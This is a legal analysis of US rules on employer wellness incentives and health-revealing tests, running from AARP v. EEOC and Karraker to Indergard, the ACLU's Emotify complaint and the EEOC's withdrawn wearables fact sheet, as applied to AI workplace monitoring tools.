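In 2016 the EEOC issued a rule, reproduced in Corada's *Incentives offered for employee wellness programs*, under which a reward or penalty would not make a programme involuntary if it stayed within 30% of the total cost of self-only cover. Unlike the HIPAA cap, this limit applied to both participatory and health-contingent programmes.

At 2026 prices, the 30% limit would allow a penalty of $2,941 a year, or about $57 a week. This is based on KFF's average premium for single cover of $9,804 a year, which includes the employer's and worker's shares. The average worker contributes $1,672 towards that premium. A worker who paid the average contribution and the full penalty would pay $4,613, nearly three times as much as a colleague who agreed to the questionnaire. The penalty would take 7.7% of the pay of someone earning $38,000, KFF's threshold for lower-wage work, and 3.6%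 for someone earning $82,000, its threshold for higher-wage work.

AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, sued in October 2016. It argued that the choice was not voluntary because workers who could not afford such a penalty would have to reveal their medical information. The EEOC replied that AARP could not sue, because the member it relied on faced an incentive of only 2%. His employer paid an extra 1% of the premium for staff who completed a questionnaire and another 1% for those who had a screening. Judge John Bates (2017), in *AARP v. EEOC*, rejected the EEOC's argument because the man was paying more for insurance as a result of keeping his medical information private.

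Bates found from dictionaries that "voluntary" could plausibly mean either free from coercion or done without payment. The second meaning would make any incentive unlawful. The EEOC had chosen the first, and Bates accepted that it could. AARP itself conceded that some level of incentive might be lawful. The remaining question was whether the agency had a good reason for choosing 30%.

The EEOC offered three reasons for the 30% limit, chiefly consistency with HIPAA, where Congress had already approved that figure. Judge Bates answered that Congress chose it for a law about insurance prices that has no requirement of voluntariness, so the number was never a measure of whether anyone was free to refuse. The EEOC's rule was also inconsistent with HIPAA. It capped incentives for participatory programmes, which HIPAA leaves uncapped and which made up most wellness programmes, and it calculated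 the 30% from the cost of self-only cover even where HIPAA would use the cost of family cover.

The agency also relied on "current insurance rates", but admitted in court that its records contained no analysis of them. Finally, it cited a letter from the American Heart Association, which endorsed 30% without explaining why that level left people free to refuse. The association conceded that the figure was "not entirely consistent with voluntary".

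Bates gave particular weight to the EEOC's failure to examine or answer comments about the penalty's effect on employees. On 2014 premiums, a 30% penalty came to about $1,800 a year. Commenters had told the agency that this would double the cost of insurance for most employees and equalled roughly two months' rent. They had also warned that it would be hardest on people with low incomes, among whom disabled people are overrepresented.

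Bates wrote that whether an incentive coerces is a matter of degree on which courts should defer to the agency, and that the case would probably have been different if the agency had explained and supported its 30% figure. He did not hold that 30% is coercive, so the decision gives a worker little help against an employer that charges 10% or even 30%. It establishes that an agency cannot define "voluntary" by borrowing a number from insurance law without justifying it.

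Judge Bates at first left the rule in place because employers had already designed their 2017 health plans around it. He added that striking it down would not help workers who had already disclosed their medical information, since "this information cannot be made confidential again". The EEOC then proposed a timetable under which a replacement would not have applied until about 2021. In December 2017 Bates struck down the incentive provision, effective 1 January 2019, and the agency removed it from its regulations.

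### The 2021 proposal and the rule today

The EEOC tried again in January 2021. *Proposed EEOC Regulations Prohibit Offering More Than De Minimis Incentives* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021) describes a proposal that would let employers offer only a token incentive, such as a water bottle or a gift card of modest value, for most programmes that asked about disability or examined workers. Certain health-contingent programmes tied to a group health plan could still offer up to the HIPAA maximum. The law firm Fisher Phillips reported that the agency believed workers would feel coerced by anything more than a minimal incentive.

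The proposal nearly reversed the pattern of the insurance rules. HIPAA does not limit payment for filling in a questionnaire, while the EEOC would have allowed only a token reward. This makes sense if the worry is that employers buy medical information, because a participatory programme of that kind pays only for information. That worry makes the exception for health-contingent programmes harder to defend. A worker who has to show a low cholesterol reading reveals at least as much as one who fills in a form, yet the employer could have made nearly $3,000 depend on the reading.

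The proposal never took effect. A new administration froze pending regulations on 20 January 2021, and the EEOC withdrew it in February, before it was officially published.

The EEOC's *Medical examinations and inquiries specifically permitted* (2024) has the word "Reserved" where the incentive limit used to be, as does the April 2026 text in J. J. Keller's *Medical examinations and inquiries specifically permitted* (2026). Two other paragraphs still refer to the removed limit, although the agency deleted the matching discussion from the regulation's appendix in July 2024. The EEOC's 2026 regulatory agenda has ten pending items, of which the agency singles out one as a key priority, the repeal of a requirement that employers report data on their workforce.

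Groom Law Group, an employee benefits law firm, calls the size of incentives a substantial "gray" area. A new limit would also be harder to defend in court than the old one. Bates applied *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a judge would now have to decide independently what "voluntary" means.

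Some lawyers would ban incentives altogether instead of arguing over their size. In a law journal comment written while the 30% limit still stood, Brody proposed what she called a zero-incentive rule, under which employers could neither require participation nor penalise refusal. She argued that this best fits Congress's aim of protecting workers from discrimination. The argument for allowing incentives is that they increase participation, as evidence before the EEOC in 2016 showed, and a health programme that few people join can do little for anyone's health. Which argument prevails depends on whether the exception exists to promote health programmes or only to permit them, and the text of the ADA does not settle that.

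The rest of the current rule is still in force. An employer may not require anyone to take part, deny insurance to those who stay out, or retaliate against them. It must give workers a notice they are likely to understand, describing what medical information the programme will collect, what it is for and who will see it. The programme must also be "reasonably designed" to promote health. A programme that only collects measurements, without giving workers results or advice, fails that test unless the employer uses the data to design a programme for some of the conditions it finds. A programme that exists mainly to forecast the employer's health costs also fails.

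The rule also allows the employer to receive the information only in aggregate form that is not reasonably likely to identify anyone, except for a few purposes, such as running the health plan.

New federal guidance in August 2026 left all this unchanged because it concerns HIPAA. Some employers add a surcharge to the premiums of tobacco users and remove it once the worker completes a course on quitting. In 2013 the three departments wrote that a worker who finished such an alternative on 1 April must also get the reward for January to March. Under the new guidance, they will not act against a plan that gives the reward only from April onwards. The highest surcharge HIPAA allows is $4,902 a year on the average single premium, and at that rate the worker would lose about $1,226. Groom Law Group counts more than 80 proposed class actions over tobacco surcharges, in which the reward for earlier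 months is the key issue, and the departments' promise does not necessarily stop workers from suing.

### Yale's weekly fee

The Yale case, the most prominent challenge to a wellness fee since *AARP v. EEOC*, was settled without a ruling. Yale University required certain union employees and their spouses to have medical tests, including mammograms, colonoscopies and diabetes screening, or pay $25 a week ($1,300 a year) to opt out. Kutak Rock's *Settlement Reached in Case Alleging Wellness Program Coercion* (2022) notes that Yale deducted the money from employees' pay.

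Workers represented by AARP's charitable foundation sued Yale, arguing that the fee made the programme involuntary under the ADA and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which limits what employers may learn about workers' genes and their families' health. Yale reasonably replied that it had designed the programme with the unions and, as HR Dive reported, had done so while federal rules allowed such fees. The EEOC's old limit, about $1,800 a year on 2014 premiums, would have allowed Yale's $1,300 fee.

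Under the settlement that a judge approved in November 2022, Yale kept the programme but agreed not to charge the fee for four years, to change how it transferred the health data, and to pay $1.29 million (AARP, 2022). More than 6,000 people were eligible, so the average share was at most about $215 before legal costs, though individual cheques ran up to $1,300. A university spokeswoman described the settlement as a way to avoid expensive litigation.

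The Yale settlement binds only the parties, and no judge decided whether a fee of $25 a week is coercive. It influences other employers through the financial risk of a similar lawsuit, because without the EEOC's limit on incentives they can be sued over fees that had looked safe in 2016.

### The insurance safe harbour

Employers can also argue that the ADA's "safe harbor" for insurance protects a wellness programme even if it is not voluntary. This provision lets employers run a genuine benefit plan whose terms are based on underwriting or classifying risks. Broward County in Florida charged employees $20 every two weeks if they refused to complete a health questionnaire and a biometric screening. In *Seff v. Broward County*, a federal court upheld the programme as a term of the county's health plan. The county received only aggregate data, which it used to classify risks and plan future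 benefits. The federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama affirmed the decision in 2012.

In *EEOC v. Flambeau* (2015), a Wisconsin court applied the same reasoning to a manufacturer that gave health insurance only to staff who completed a questionnaire and screening. The appeals court upheld the result in 2017 without ruling on that reasoning, because the worker had resigned and the company had dropped the requirement.

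Kuczynski objected that *Seff* would let an employer charge any amount if it claimed, without actuarial evidence, that the programme might lower its costs. In 2016 the EEOC stated in its rule that the safe harbour does not apply to wellness programmes, and that paragraph survived the AARP case. An employer in Florida could still rely on the appeals court's decision in *Seff*.

The argument could extend to some AI tools, such as an insurer's software that uses app data to sort a workforce into risk groups, much as Broward County did with its questionnaires. The typing software in the clerk's office is different because her manager's weekly estimate has nothing to do with the terms of a health plan.

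### Three AI tools under both tests

Suppose the clerk's employer uses three tools. The first is a step challenge. The firm lends her a watch, an app sets targets based on her past activity, and she gets $300 off her premium if she meets them. The second is an app that asks how she is each morning and pays her $10 a month through the health plan for answering. The third is the software that already scores her typing.

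| | Step challenge on a wearable | Daily mood check-in | Silent analysis of laptop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she choose to join? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Category under HIPAA | Health-contingent, activity-only | Participatory | None that fits |
| Highest reward under HIPAA, at the average single premium | $2,941 | No limit | No reward to limit |
| Does the programme ask or examine, under the ADA? | Not if it collects only steps; probably if it collects heart data | Probably, if the questions resemble a depression questionnaire | Disputed |
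| Can the ADA's wellness exception cover it? | Yes | Yes | No |

The step challenge is easy to classify under HIPAA because the reward depends on physical activity. The cap therefore applies, and if a bad knee or a difficult pregnancy prevents the clerk from walking that far, the firm must offer her another way to earn the $300. Under the ADA, the result depends on which data the watch sends to the programme. If the programme receives only step counts, it resembles Kuczynski's exercise programme and needs no exception. But many watches also record heart rate and sleep, and Groom Law Group notes that some employers reward workers for tracking sleep as well as steps. If the programme receives such data, the EEOC may well regard it as a medical examination, in which case joining must be voluntary. The firm could not then order her to wear the watch, because the EEOC has said that such an order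 would fall outside the exception.

The incentive can also be access to medicine. Groom reports that health plans increasingly require patients who want GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, to wear fitness trackers and glucose monitors. A patient who declines the tracker loses access to the drug, so the incentive may be worth the drug's full price, which could exceed any limit the EEOC has proposed. Groom suggests that employers consider whether they can argue that the arrangement is not a wellness programme and falls under the insurance safe harbour.

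The mood app sits at the other end of HIPAA's scale. It pays the same whether she feels wonderful or dreadful, which makes it participatory, so HIPAA would allow the firm to pay $3,000 a year instead of $120. (If the app paid only for cheerful answers, it would become an outcome-based programme, and not a very informative one.)

An app's legal risk under the ADA depends largely on what it asks. Asking only "How are you?" probably carries no more risk than a manager asking the same question. If the app also asks about sleep, appetite and hopelessness, it covers many of the same symptoms as the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire, and an employer would struggle to deny that it is likely to reveal a disability.

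The wellness exception can still cover the mood app, but only under conditions that are important for AI. If the software uses a month of answers to estimate the clerk's risk of depression, the notice must describe that purpose before she joins. The app must promote her health, for example by showing her the results or offering advice. The firm may see only group figures, and perhaps not even those for a team of four, where a low average might point to one person. No current rule settles whether $10 a month leaves her free to refuse, though it would be hard to call that sum coercive.

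The typing software does not fit the HIPAA wellness rules. A lawyer could call it participatory, since the federal definition includes programmes that offer no reward, but the clerk is not participating in anything. The rules also cap rewards and require alternatives for people who miss a target, and the software offers no reward and sets no target.

The ADA's exception does not help the firm either. The firm would need an exception only if a court decided that the software counts as a medical inquiry or examination. Even then, it could not use this one, because the clerk had no choice and received no notice, so it would have to show business necessity. A monitoring policy that she signed when she was hired would not help the firm if she had to accept it to keep her job, because the firm would then have required her to take part.

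The exception could cover voluntary software that helps the clerk notice her own depression. The firm would have to explain the software to her, let her decline without any penalty to her job or insurance, and give her the results with some useful advice. The exception could not cover the weekly estimate that her manager now receives with her name on it, because the rule allows the employer only aggregate figures.

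All the limits proposed so far, whether 30% of the cost of self-only health coverage, a token gift such as a water bottle, or no incentive at all, restrict what an employer can use to get a worker to agree to share health information. They apply only when someone has asked the worker to agree.

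## Personality tests that reveal illness: Karraker v. Rent-A-Center and the 2026 Emotify complaint

An employer that never asks its workers to agree to anything medical will usually claim that its software measures something other than health, such as mood, focus or engagement. In 2005 a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim by Rent-A-Center, a US rent-to-own furniture and appliance chain, about a personality test the company used to decide which staff could become managers.

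### The test at Rent-A-Center

Most new staff at Rent-A-Center started as account managers, and to be promoted they had to take nine tests of mathematics, language, interests and personality. The tests included 502 items from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a psychological questionnaire with scales for depression, hypochondria, hysteria, paranoia and mania, among other traits. Staff marked statements as true or false, including "My soul sometimes leaves my body" and others about hearing voices or having uncontrollable fits of laughing and crying. Rent-A-Center scored all the tests together and refused to consider anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations", so a bad MMPI result alone could rule someone out.

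Three brothers, Steven, Michael and Christopher Karraker, all scored over 12. They sued on behalf of staff at 106 Illinois stores, arguing that the company's use of the MMPI violated the ADA. The trial court ruled for Rent-A-Center. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, reversed that decision in *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005).

Both sides agreed that the test counted as pre-employment because staff took it to get a new position, so the strict rule for applicants applied. Rent-A-Center chose not to argue that business necessity justified the test. It wanted a clear ruling that the MMPI was not a medical examination, which would have exempted it from these limits. The main question on appeal was therefore what counts as a medical examination.

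### Why the missing psychologist did not save the test

The judges used the EEOC's definition and seven of its factors, noting that the agency's guidance does not bind courts but offers informed judgment they can draw on. They did not go through the factors one by one. The EEOC says that one factor may be enough, and the judges wrote that the case "largely turns on" whether the MMPI is designed to reveal a mental impairment. Rent-A-Center might well have won if they had counted the factors, because answering a questionnaire is not invasive and needs no medical equipment, and no psychologist interpreted the answers.

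Rent-A-Center argued that the MMPI, as the company used it, measured only personality traits. It said the depression scale picked up the kind of feelings everyone has when a favourite team loses the World Series. At the hearing, its lawyers called this a "state of mood" and suggested that an applicant might score high because he had lost his keys that morning. Judge Terence Evans, who wrote the opinion, asked why the company would want to pass over someone who happened to feel sad on the wrong day. His question implied that the test either measured more than a day's mood or was a very poor way to choose managers.

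The trial judge had accepted a subtler argument about how the MMPI is scored. Colin Koransky, a clinical psychologist, testified that a clinical protocol serves medical purposes, while a vocational protocol concentrates on the personality traits of potential employees. The judge found that Rent-A-Center had used the vocational protocol. He also gave weight to the fact that a psychologist interprets the results in an EEOC example of a medical test that the employer claims measures only tastes and habits.

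The appeals court answered that the practical effect was similar no matter how the company scored the test. Koransky had said that the paranoia scale does not detect any disorder, though a high score may contribute to a diagnosis of paranoid personality disorder. The judges accepted this, but thought that someone with the disorder would probably score high and could lose a promotion as a result. They concluded that the MMPI was a medical examination because it was "designed, at least in part, to reveal mental illness" and hurt the job prospects of people with a mental disability. In a footnote they added that this was so "regardless of the scoring system".

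This reasoning weakens the defence that a mood score is too inaccurate to count as health information. The judges asked whether an ill person would probably score high, not what share of high scorers were ill. For the voice model that Karlin and colleagues tested, the answer is yes, because its sensitivity is 72%, even though about 18% of its high scorers in an ordinary office would be ill. A tool that performs at chance has a better defence, because it would not hurt people with depression more than anyone else.

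A court that gave more weight to the employer's intent might decide differently. The EEOC's 1995 guidance says that whether a psychological test is medical depends partly on the employer's intent in giving it. The judges cited that guidance, but their list of factors, like the one the EEOC issued in 2000, omits what the employer is trying to learn. They gave little weight to Rent-A-Center's insistence that it wanted to learn only about personality traits, which was relevant to that factor.

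### Mood software sold as a productivity product

Suppose the clerk's employer replaces its weekly depression estimate with a product that scores "engagement" from typing and recorded calls, and the vendor's brochure does not mention illness. Under *Karraker*, the brochure would not settle whether the ADA's limits apply, because Rent-A-Center lost even though it described its test in terms of personality. The court looked at how the test was designed and how it affected people with a mental disability.

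If the vendor trained the model on totals from the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire and then renamed the output, its product closely resembles the MMPI with a vocational scoring protocol, because only the presentation of the measurement has changed. The clerk's lawyers would therefore want to see the training data and the vendor's own validation studies, which would be better evidence of the product's design than its marketing.

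It is harder to show that a test was designed to reveal illness when nobody chose what the software should look for. According to the EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms*, developers of AI for employers typically rely partly on the computer's analysis of data to choose the criteria. A vendor might train a model to predict next month's sales from call recordings, and the model might learn that slow speech and frequent pauses predict lower sales. Agents with depression would then tend to score badly, even though nobody designed the model to reveal depression.

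*Karraker* does not clearly cover the sales model, because the court relied on design and effect together and never said that effect alone would be enough. A worker harmed by the effect has a more natural claim under another part of the ADA, which bans tests that tend to screen out people with disabilities unless the employer can show they are job-related and necessary. That claim could help an agent who lost a promotion because of her score, but it would do little for one whose manager only saw the score. The limit on medical examinations protects her from the test itself.

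The "state of mood" argument is also more convincing for some software than it was for the MMPI. A call centre has an obvious reason to care how an agent sounds today, because customers hear her. A tool that prompts her to slow down and then discards the reading could fairly be said to measure a passing mood. Rent-A-Center had no such reason to care about mood on the day of the test, because it was choosing people for promotion. A call centre that stored six months of readings and used them to choose team leaders would have to answer Judge Evans's question about why a passing mood should matter to a promotion.

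The clerk could rely on the decision only to a limited extent. The Karrakers sat a test and answered its questions, so the court did not have to decide whether an employer "requires" an examination when it analyses ordinary work. The court also did not consider business necessity, which an employer could plead if it used the software only on people in their current jobs. Steven Karraker also claimed that Rent-A-Center had failed to promote him, but he lost that claim because he had not filed a charge with the EEOC within 300 days. The only promotion he wanted had gone to someone else more than two years earlier. Karraker knew about the test, but a clerk who does not know that the software exists could easily miss the deadline, unless a court agreed to extend it.

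Courts outside the Seventh Circuit need not follow *Karraker*. *The ADA and Personality Testing*, a 2008 commentary in the law review MTTLR, describes a split between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits over MMPI-based tests and argues that the Seventh Circuit was right.

### The employer's best reply

The EEOC allows employers to give honesty and personality tests, and a vendor of engagement software would say that its product is one of them. The agency's example is an invented "IFIB Personality Test" that reflects only whether an applicant is likely to lie. The judges in *Karraker* also accepted that some traits may be relevant to a job, such as working well in groups or being comfortable in a fast-paced office. An engagement score sounds much more like a measure of these traits than like a paranoia scale.

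A good practical argument supports this reply. Personality and mental illness overlap, so a shy applicant and one with social anxiety may give the same answers about meeting strangers, and some people with depression will score low on cheerfulness. If every test on which people with a disorder do worse counted as medical, employers could hardly use personality tests, and the EEOC's permission to use them would mean little. *Karraker* avoids this result by requiring proof that the test was designed to reveal illness.

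But the permission is limited to tests "designed and used to measure only things such as honesty, tastes, and habits". A dashboard that reports punctuality, teamwork and "burnout risk" measures more than habits, and the vendor's decision to include burnout risk would be hard to explain except as an interest in health.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group, has argued that even a test with no medical content can amount to a health inquiry. The ACLU's *In re Aon Consulting FTC Act complaint* (2024) asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to act against the consultancy Aon over its hiring products, including a personality test called ADEPT-15. According to the news site Legal Dive, the ACLU alleged an "inherent overlap" between what the test measures and characteristics closely related to the diagnostic criteria for autism and mental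 health disabilities. It also alleged that Aon's video interview platform uses AI to identify remarks that track the same assessment. This is closer to health inference than a questionnaire is, because the applicant is only answering interview questions.

The ACLU had also filed EEOC charges against Aon and an employer that used its tests, on behalf of an autistic applicant with mental health disabilities. The charges alleged ADA violations and were still pending in May 2024.

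### The complaint about Emotify

On 6 October the ACLU (2026) and its Northern California affiliate filed a complaint with the California Civil Rights Department about Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests to employers. The complaint focuses on Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence". The groups ask the department to investigate their allegations.

Emotify is a 20-minute test with three parts, according to Criteria Corp's *Emotify* help page. In the first, the applicant has three seconds to identify the emotion on a face, for 30 rounds. In the second, the applicant reads about ten everyday situations and predicts how the people involved will feel. In the third, the applicant picks the most effective way to manage an emotion, for 14 rounds. The employer receives a percentile that ranks the applicant against other test takers, with separate scores for perceiving, understanding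 and managing emotions. Emotify is the reverse of emotion recognition software because the applicant reads the faces and the software scores the answers.

The ACLU alleges that the test closely mirrors clinical diagnostic tests for autism and related conditions and may screen out qualified people who have them. It also argues that the test is likely to reveal information about a disability, which would make it a disability-related inquiry or a medical or psychological examination. The ACLU relies on both the ADA and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which forbid such inquiries and examinations before a conditional job offer. One of its lawyers called using a test so close to a diagnostic tool early in hiring "patently unlawful." In the complaint, the ACLU also raises concerns about Criteria's AI tools for video interviews and for proctoring tests, which it says can perform worse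 for disabled applicants and people with accents.

Criteria Corp does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly, but its marketing suggests how it would respond. On its *Emotify* product page, the company calls the test "ability-based" and "job-relevant", says it has validated the test extensively, and recommends it for managers, sales staff and customer service. *It Works Without Words* gives the company some support. The paper reports on a different face-matching test, validated on working adults, and describes recognising other people's emotions as a skill that can be important for job performance and leadership.

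If Emotify counts as a medical test, Criteria's customers cannot defend giving it to applicants by showing that the skill matters at work, because the rule for applicants makes no exception for job-related medical tests. Proof that Emotify predicts good customer service would help only against the separate claim that it screens out autistic applicants. Whether the test is medical therefore matters more for applicants than for existing staff, whose employer could still plead business necessity.

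*Karraker* helps the ACLU less than the EEOC's 1995 guidance does. Psychologists already used the MMPI's scales in diagnosis when Rent-A-Center bought its test, while the ACLU's published account alleges only that Emotify resembles diagnostic tools. Criteria can say that it designed Emotify to measure a skill. The EEOC guidance classes a psychological examination as medical if it provides "evidence that would lead to identifying a mental disorder or impairment". That standard depends on what the results reveal, regardless of the developer's intent.

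Even so, people may misread a face in three seconds because they are nervous, tired or using a small screen, or because they grew up with different habits of expression. Criteria could therefore compare a low percentile to a poor attendance record, which the EEOC lets employers ask about because it has many possible causes. The ACLU would need evidence of how both groups perform on the test to show that the score separates autistic applicants from others much more sharply than an attendance record would.

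## Devices that measure the body: Indergard v. Georgia-Pacific and the EEOC's wearables fact sheet

An employer that records a worker's pulse can't say, as the seller of a personality test can, that it is measuring a skill or a trait. Its natural defence is that it only wanted to know whether she could do the job. Georgia-Pacific, a US paper manufacturer, argued this about Kris Indergard, a worker at its Wauna mill. In *Indergard v. Georgia-Pacific Corp* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the argument, partly because of a heart rate reading of the kind that a watch can now take all day.

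### Two days of tests

Indergard went on leave in December 2003 for knee surgery. Her surgeon cleared her to return in March 2005 with permanent restrictions, which he lifted that October. Company policy required employees returning from medical leave to take a "physical capacity evaluation", so Georgia-Pacific sent her to an occupational therapy firm for two days in November.

Much of the evaluation simulated job tasks. Indergard lifted and carried weights, poured sand from heavy buckets, pushed a sled and walked on a treadmill. But the therapist also took her medical history, asked about pain and medication, measured her blood pressure, felt her knees, compared the movement of her joints with normal limits, and made notes on her cognitive ability and attitude. After the treadmill test, the therapist recorded her heart rate and wrote that she needed "increased oxygen" and had "poor aerobic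 fitness".

The therapist concluded that Indergard could not lift the 65 pounds the company listed for her old job, or the 75 pounds for the next job open to her. Indergard had already disputed both figures. Georgia-Pacific dismissed her in February 2006 under a union agreement that allowed it to do so after two years of leave, and she sued.

### Why a pulse reading made the test medical

The EEOC allows employers to give agility and fitness tests at any time, as long as they exclude medical measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The trial court had decided that Indergard's evaluation was not a medical examination, but two of the three appeal judges disagreed.

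The therapist noted that Indergard walked on the treadmill for twenty minutes at 2.8 miles an hour without signs of pain. The judges wrote that the test might have counted as a measure of performance if the notes had stopped there. But the therapist also recorded her heart rate and commented on her breathing, which was unnecessary for showing that she could finish the walk and which the EEOC's condition ruled out.

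Georgia-Pacific relied on the lower court's view that the readings were a safety precaution. The appeals court pointed out that the therapist took Indergard's pulse both before and after the walk, and said that even if taking it was prudent, including it in the report to the employer was unnecessary. By that reasoning, a helmet that warns a builder when he is overheating, without sharing the reading, should be easier to defend than one that sends his temperature to the site office.

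The judges also applied the EEOC's seven factors, which the Seventh Circuit had not done in *Karraker*, and found that at least four favoured Indergard. A licensed therapist gave the test and interpreted the results, the test recorded how her body responded to effort, and its "broad reach" made it capable of revealing impairments. The evaluation was not invasive, which helped the company. The judges expressed no opinion on the setting and found the evidence about medical equipment unclear, since it consisted of one blood pressure cuff.

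The court's treatment of the design factor in *Indergard* is the part of the decision most useful to workers and most open to attack. The EEOC asks whether a test "is designed to reveal" an impairment. The court accepted that the company's purpose may well have been to find out whether Indergard could return to work, but it counted the factor in her favour because the test was *capable* of revealing an impairment. *Karraker* had required that a test be designed at least partly to reveal mental illness. The wording in *Indergard* would be much better for a worker scored by software that was built to predict sales but also picked up signs of depression.

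Courts are unlikely to read that wording as broadly as it allows, though, because with good enough software, almost any record of someone's work is capable of revealing an illness. Indergard's evaluation also included direct questions about pain and medication.

### The dissent

Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain, dissenting, thought the majority had confused intent with effect. In his view, an examination is medical if it is designed to reveal a disability, and this one was designed to find out whether a worker with bad knees could safely return to a job involving heavy lifting. No doctor or nurse had examined her, and nobody had drawn blood or taken a scan. He accused the EEOC of reading the word "medical" out of the statute, since any test of a returning worker's fitness is meant to gather information about health.

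He also objected that a single pulse reading could turn two days of permitted exercises into a medical examination. He warned that an examiner who saw a worker in distress would then hesitate to check her pulse, and that employers might stop testing returning workers, which could lead to new injuries. This is a fair criticism of the EEOC's condition. The majority partly answered it by saying that the readings did not belong in the report, since an examiner could check the pulse for safety and leave it out.

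O'Scannlain also objected that the pulse reading had not harmed Indergard, because she lost her job over the lifting test, which an employer may give. The majority replied that a court should judge the evaluation as a whole, because otherwise employers could gather medical information in one part of a test and attribute every decision to another part.

The appeal judges sent the case back for the trial court to determine whether the evaluation was job-related and consistent with business necessity, so they did not decide whether it was lawful. The trial court had doubted that it met this standard because the company had not shown that it tested only the essential functions of Indergard's jobs. In *Indergard v. Georgia-Pacific Corporation* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon refused the company partial summary judgment (a ruling without trial). It found enough evidence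 that the evaluation had caused her losses, since the company seemed to have relied on the lifting tests and those went beyond a physical examination.

The clerk can use *Indergard* to make a new argument about her keyboard. Her manager can judge her typing from her speed and errors without the depression estimate, much as Indergard's employer could tell that she had finished the walk without taking her pulse. The argument would be stronger if the clerk had taken a test, as Indergard did when her employer ordered her to spend two days being examined by a therapist, but the clerk has only been doing her job.

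### The EEOC's rule on collecting data from wearables

On 19 December 2024 the EEOC published a short fact sheet, *Using Wearable Technologies Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws*, that applied its rules to devices. It covered devices including watches and rings that monitor a worker's condition, helmets that measure the brain's electrical activity or detect emotions, location trackers and powered supports.

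The first part of the fact sheet covers collection. An employer that uses wearables to gather information on a worker's physical or mental condition "may be conducting" a medical examination, and the EEOC's examples are blood pressure monitors, eye trackers and brain-wave tests. An employer may also be making a disability-related inquiry if it directs workers to provide health information in connection with a device. According to the EEOC's press release (2024), this includes setting up the device. A watch that requires a worker to enter her medications before it will start could therefore involve a disability-related inquiry when she fills in the form and a medical examination when it starts to read her pulse.

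If the ADA's limits apply, the employer must show business necessity for a specific employee or qualify for an exception. The EEOC listed three exceptions: federal safety rules, voluntary health programmes, and certain jobs that affect public safety, such as policing and firefighting. It thought assessing whether an individual worker's condition makes them dangerous would have fairly little relevance to wearables. Employers tend to issue devices to whole teams, which fits badly with a test applied to one person at a time.

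The agency illustrated the rule with a worker called Marco, whose employer orders him to wear a tracking watch that collects his vital signs, his gait and other medical information. The exception for voluntary programmes cannot apply because he has no choice. The EEOC said only that the watch "may be" a medical examination.

That hedge is understandable, since Marco wears the watch at work, it does not pierce his skin, and no health professional straps it on or reads it. *Indergard* helps him more than a count of the factors would suggest, because the judges treated a heart rate reading as strong evidence by itself before they counted the factors. Marco's case would be weaker if his watch recorded only his gait, which could pass as a measure of how he moves around the warehouse.

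### Inferring pregnancy and menopause

The EEOC addressed the conclusions software draws in a separate part of the fact sheet, on how employers use the information. In one example, an employer infers from heart rate, fatigue or temperature readings that a worker is pregnant, then fires her or forces her to take unpaid leave. In another, an employer predicts menopause from skin temperature and variations in heart rate, then denies the worker a promotion. Other examples include firing someone for an elevated heart rate caused by a heart condition, and penalising workers with dark skin based on readings from devices that are less accurate for them.

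The pregnancy and menopause examples each involve an inference followed by a decision that harms the worker. The EEOC presented them as possible violations of the laws against sex, age or disability discrimination. It added that misusing the data to identify a protected characteristic could separately breach the ADA's duty to keep medical information confidential. It did not describe the inference as a disability-related inquiry or a medical examination.

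This hardly matters for a watch, because taking the readings may already be a medical examination, and the employer would have to justify it before any software analysed them. But it leaves a gap where the raw data is not medical. An employer that predicts a pregnancy from badge records or typing but does not act on the prediction has not taken the second step in either example. The collection rule would not obviously help the worker, and the fact sheet does not cover devices that nobody wears.

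One of the EEOC's examples comes closer to a ban on finding out about health. An employer tracks a worker who spends his lunch break taking a parent to a dialysis centre, then asks about or researches the reason for the visit in a way that elicits genetic information, which includes family medical history. The EEOC objected to the research as well as the questions, but it could rely on the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act to do so.

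Under the EEOC's approach, an employer could breach its confidentiality duty without leaking anything, simply by using medical data to infer that a worker is pregnant. The duty would cover Marco's pulse if reading it is a medical examination, but it may not cover the clerk's keystrokes.

### The fact sheet's removal

The fact sheet was online for about two months at most. In January 2025 President Trump cancelled the previous administration's executive order on AI and told agencies to review what they had done under it. Cullen (2025), in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*, reported that the EEOC took down several AI documents on Monday 27 January. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), by the law firm Cooley, lists the fact sheet among the documents that had disappeared by 21 February, along with the agency's 2022 document on AI and the ADA and its 2023 document on AI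 and Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination by race, sex and religion. The 2022 document described how vendors let software choose its own criteria and warned that AI tools could make impermissible inquiries about disability.

None of this changed the statute. The National Law Review (2026) notes that the missing documents were non-binding technical assistance. But the EEOC's more recent plans do not replace that guidance. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the agency's new strategic plan has no priority or performance measure for AI.

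The agency has also withdrawn more authoritative documents. *EEOC Rescinds 2024 Enforcement Guidance on Workplace Harassment* (Saiber, 2026) explains that after a Texas court struck down part of the harassment guidance in May 2025, the rest stayed in effect because the commission had no quorum until October. The commission rescinded the rest in January 2026. *EEOC Rescinds Guidance on Permissible Affirmative Action* (Paretti and Goldstein, 2026) describes the withdrawal of guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to drop its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices that discriminate unintentionally.

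| EEOC document | Subject | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on applicants, 1995 | Health questions and examinations before a job offer | Still in force |
| Guidance on employees, 2000 | Health questions and examinations at work | Still in force |
| Technical assistance, May 2022 | AI and the ADA | Removed early 2025 |
| Technical assistance, May 2023 | AI and Title VII | Removed early 2025 |
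| Fact sheet, December 2024 | Wearables | Removed early 2025 |
| Harassment guidance, 2024 | Harassment at work | Rescinded January 2026 |
| Affirmative action guidelines | Voluntary programmes under Title VII | Rescinded June 2026 |
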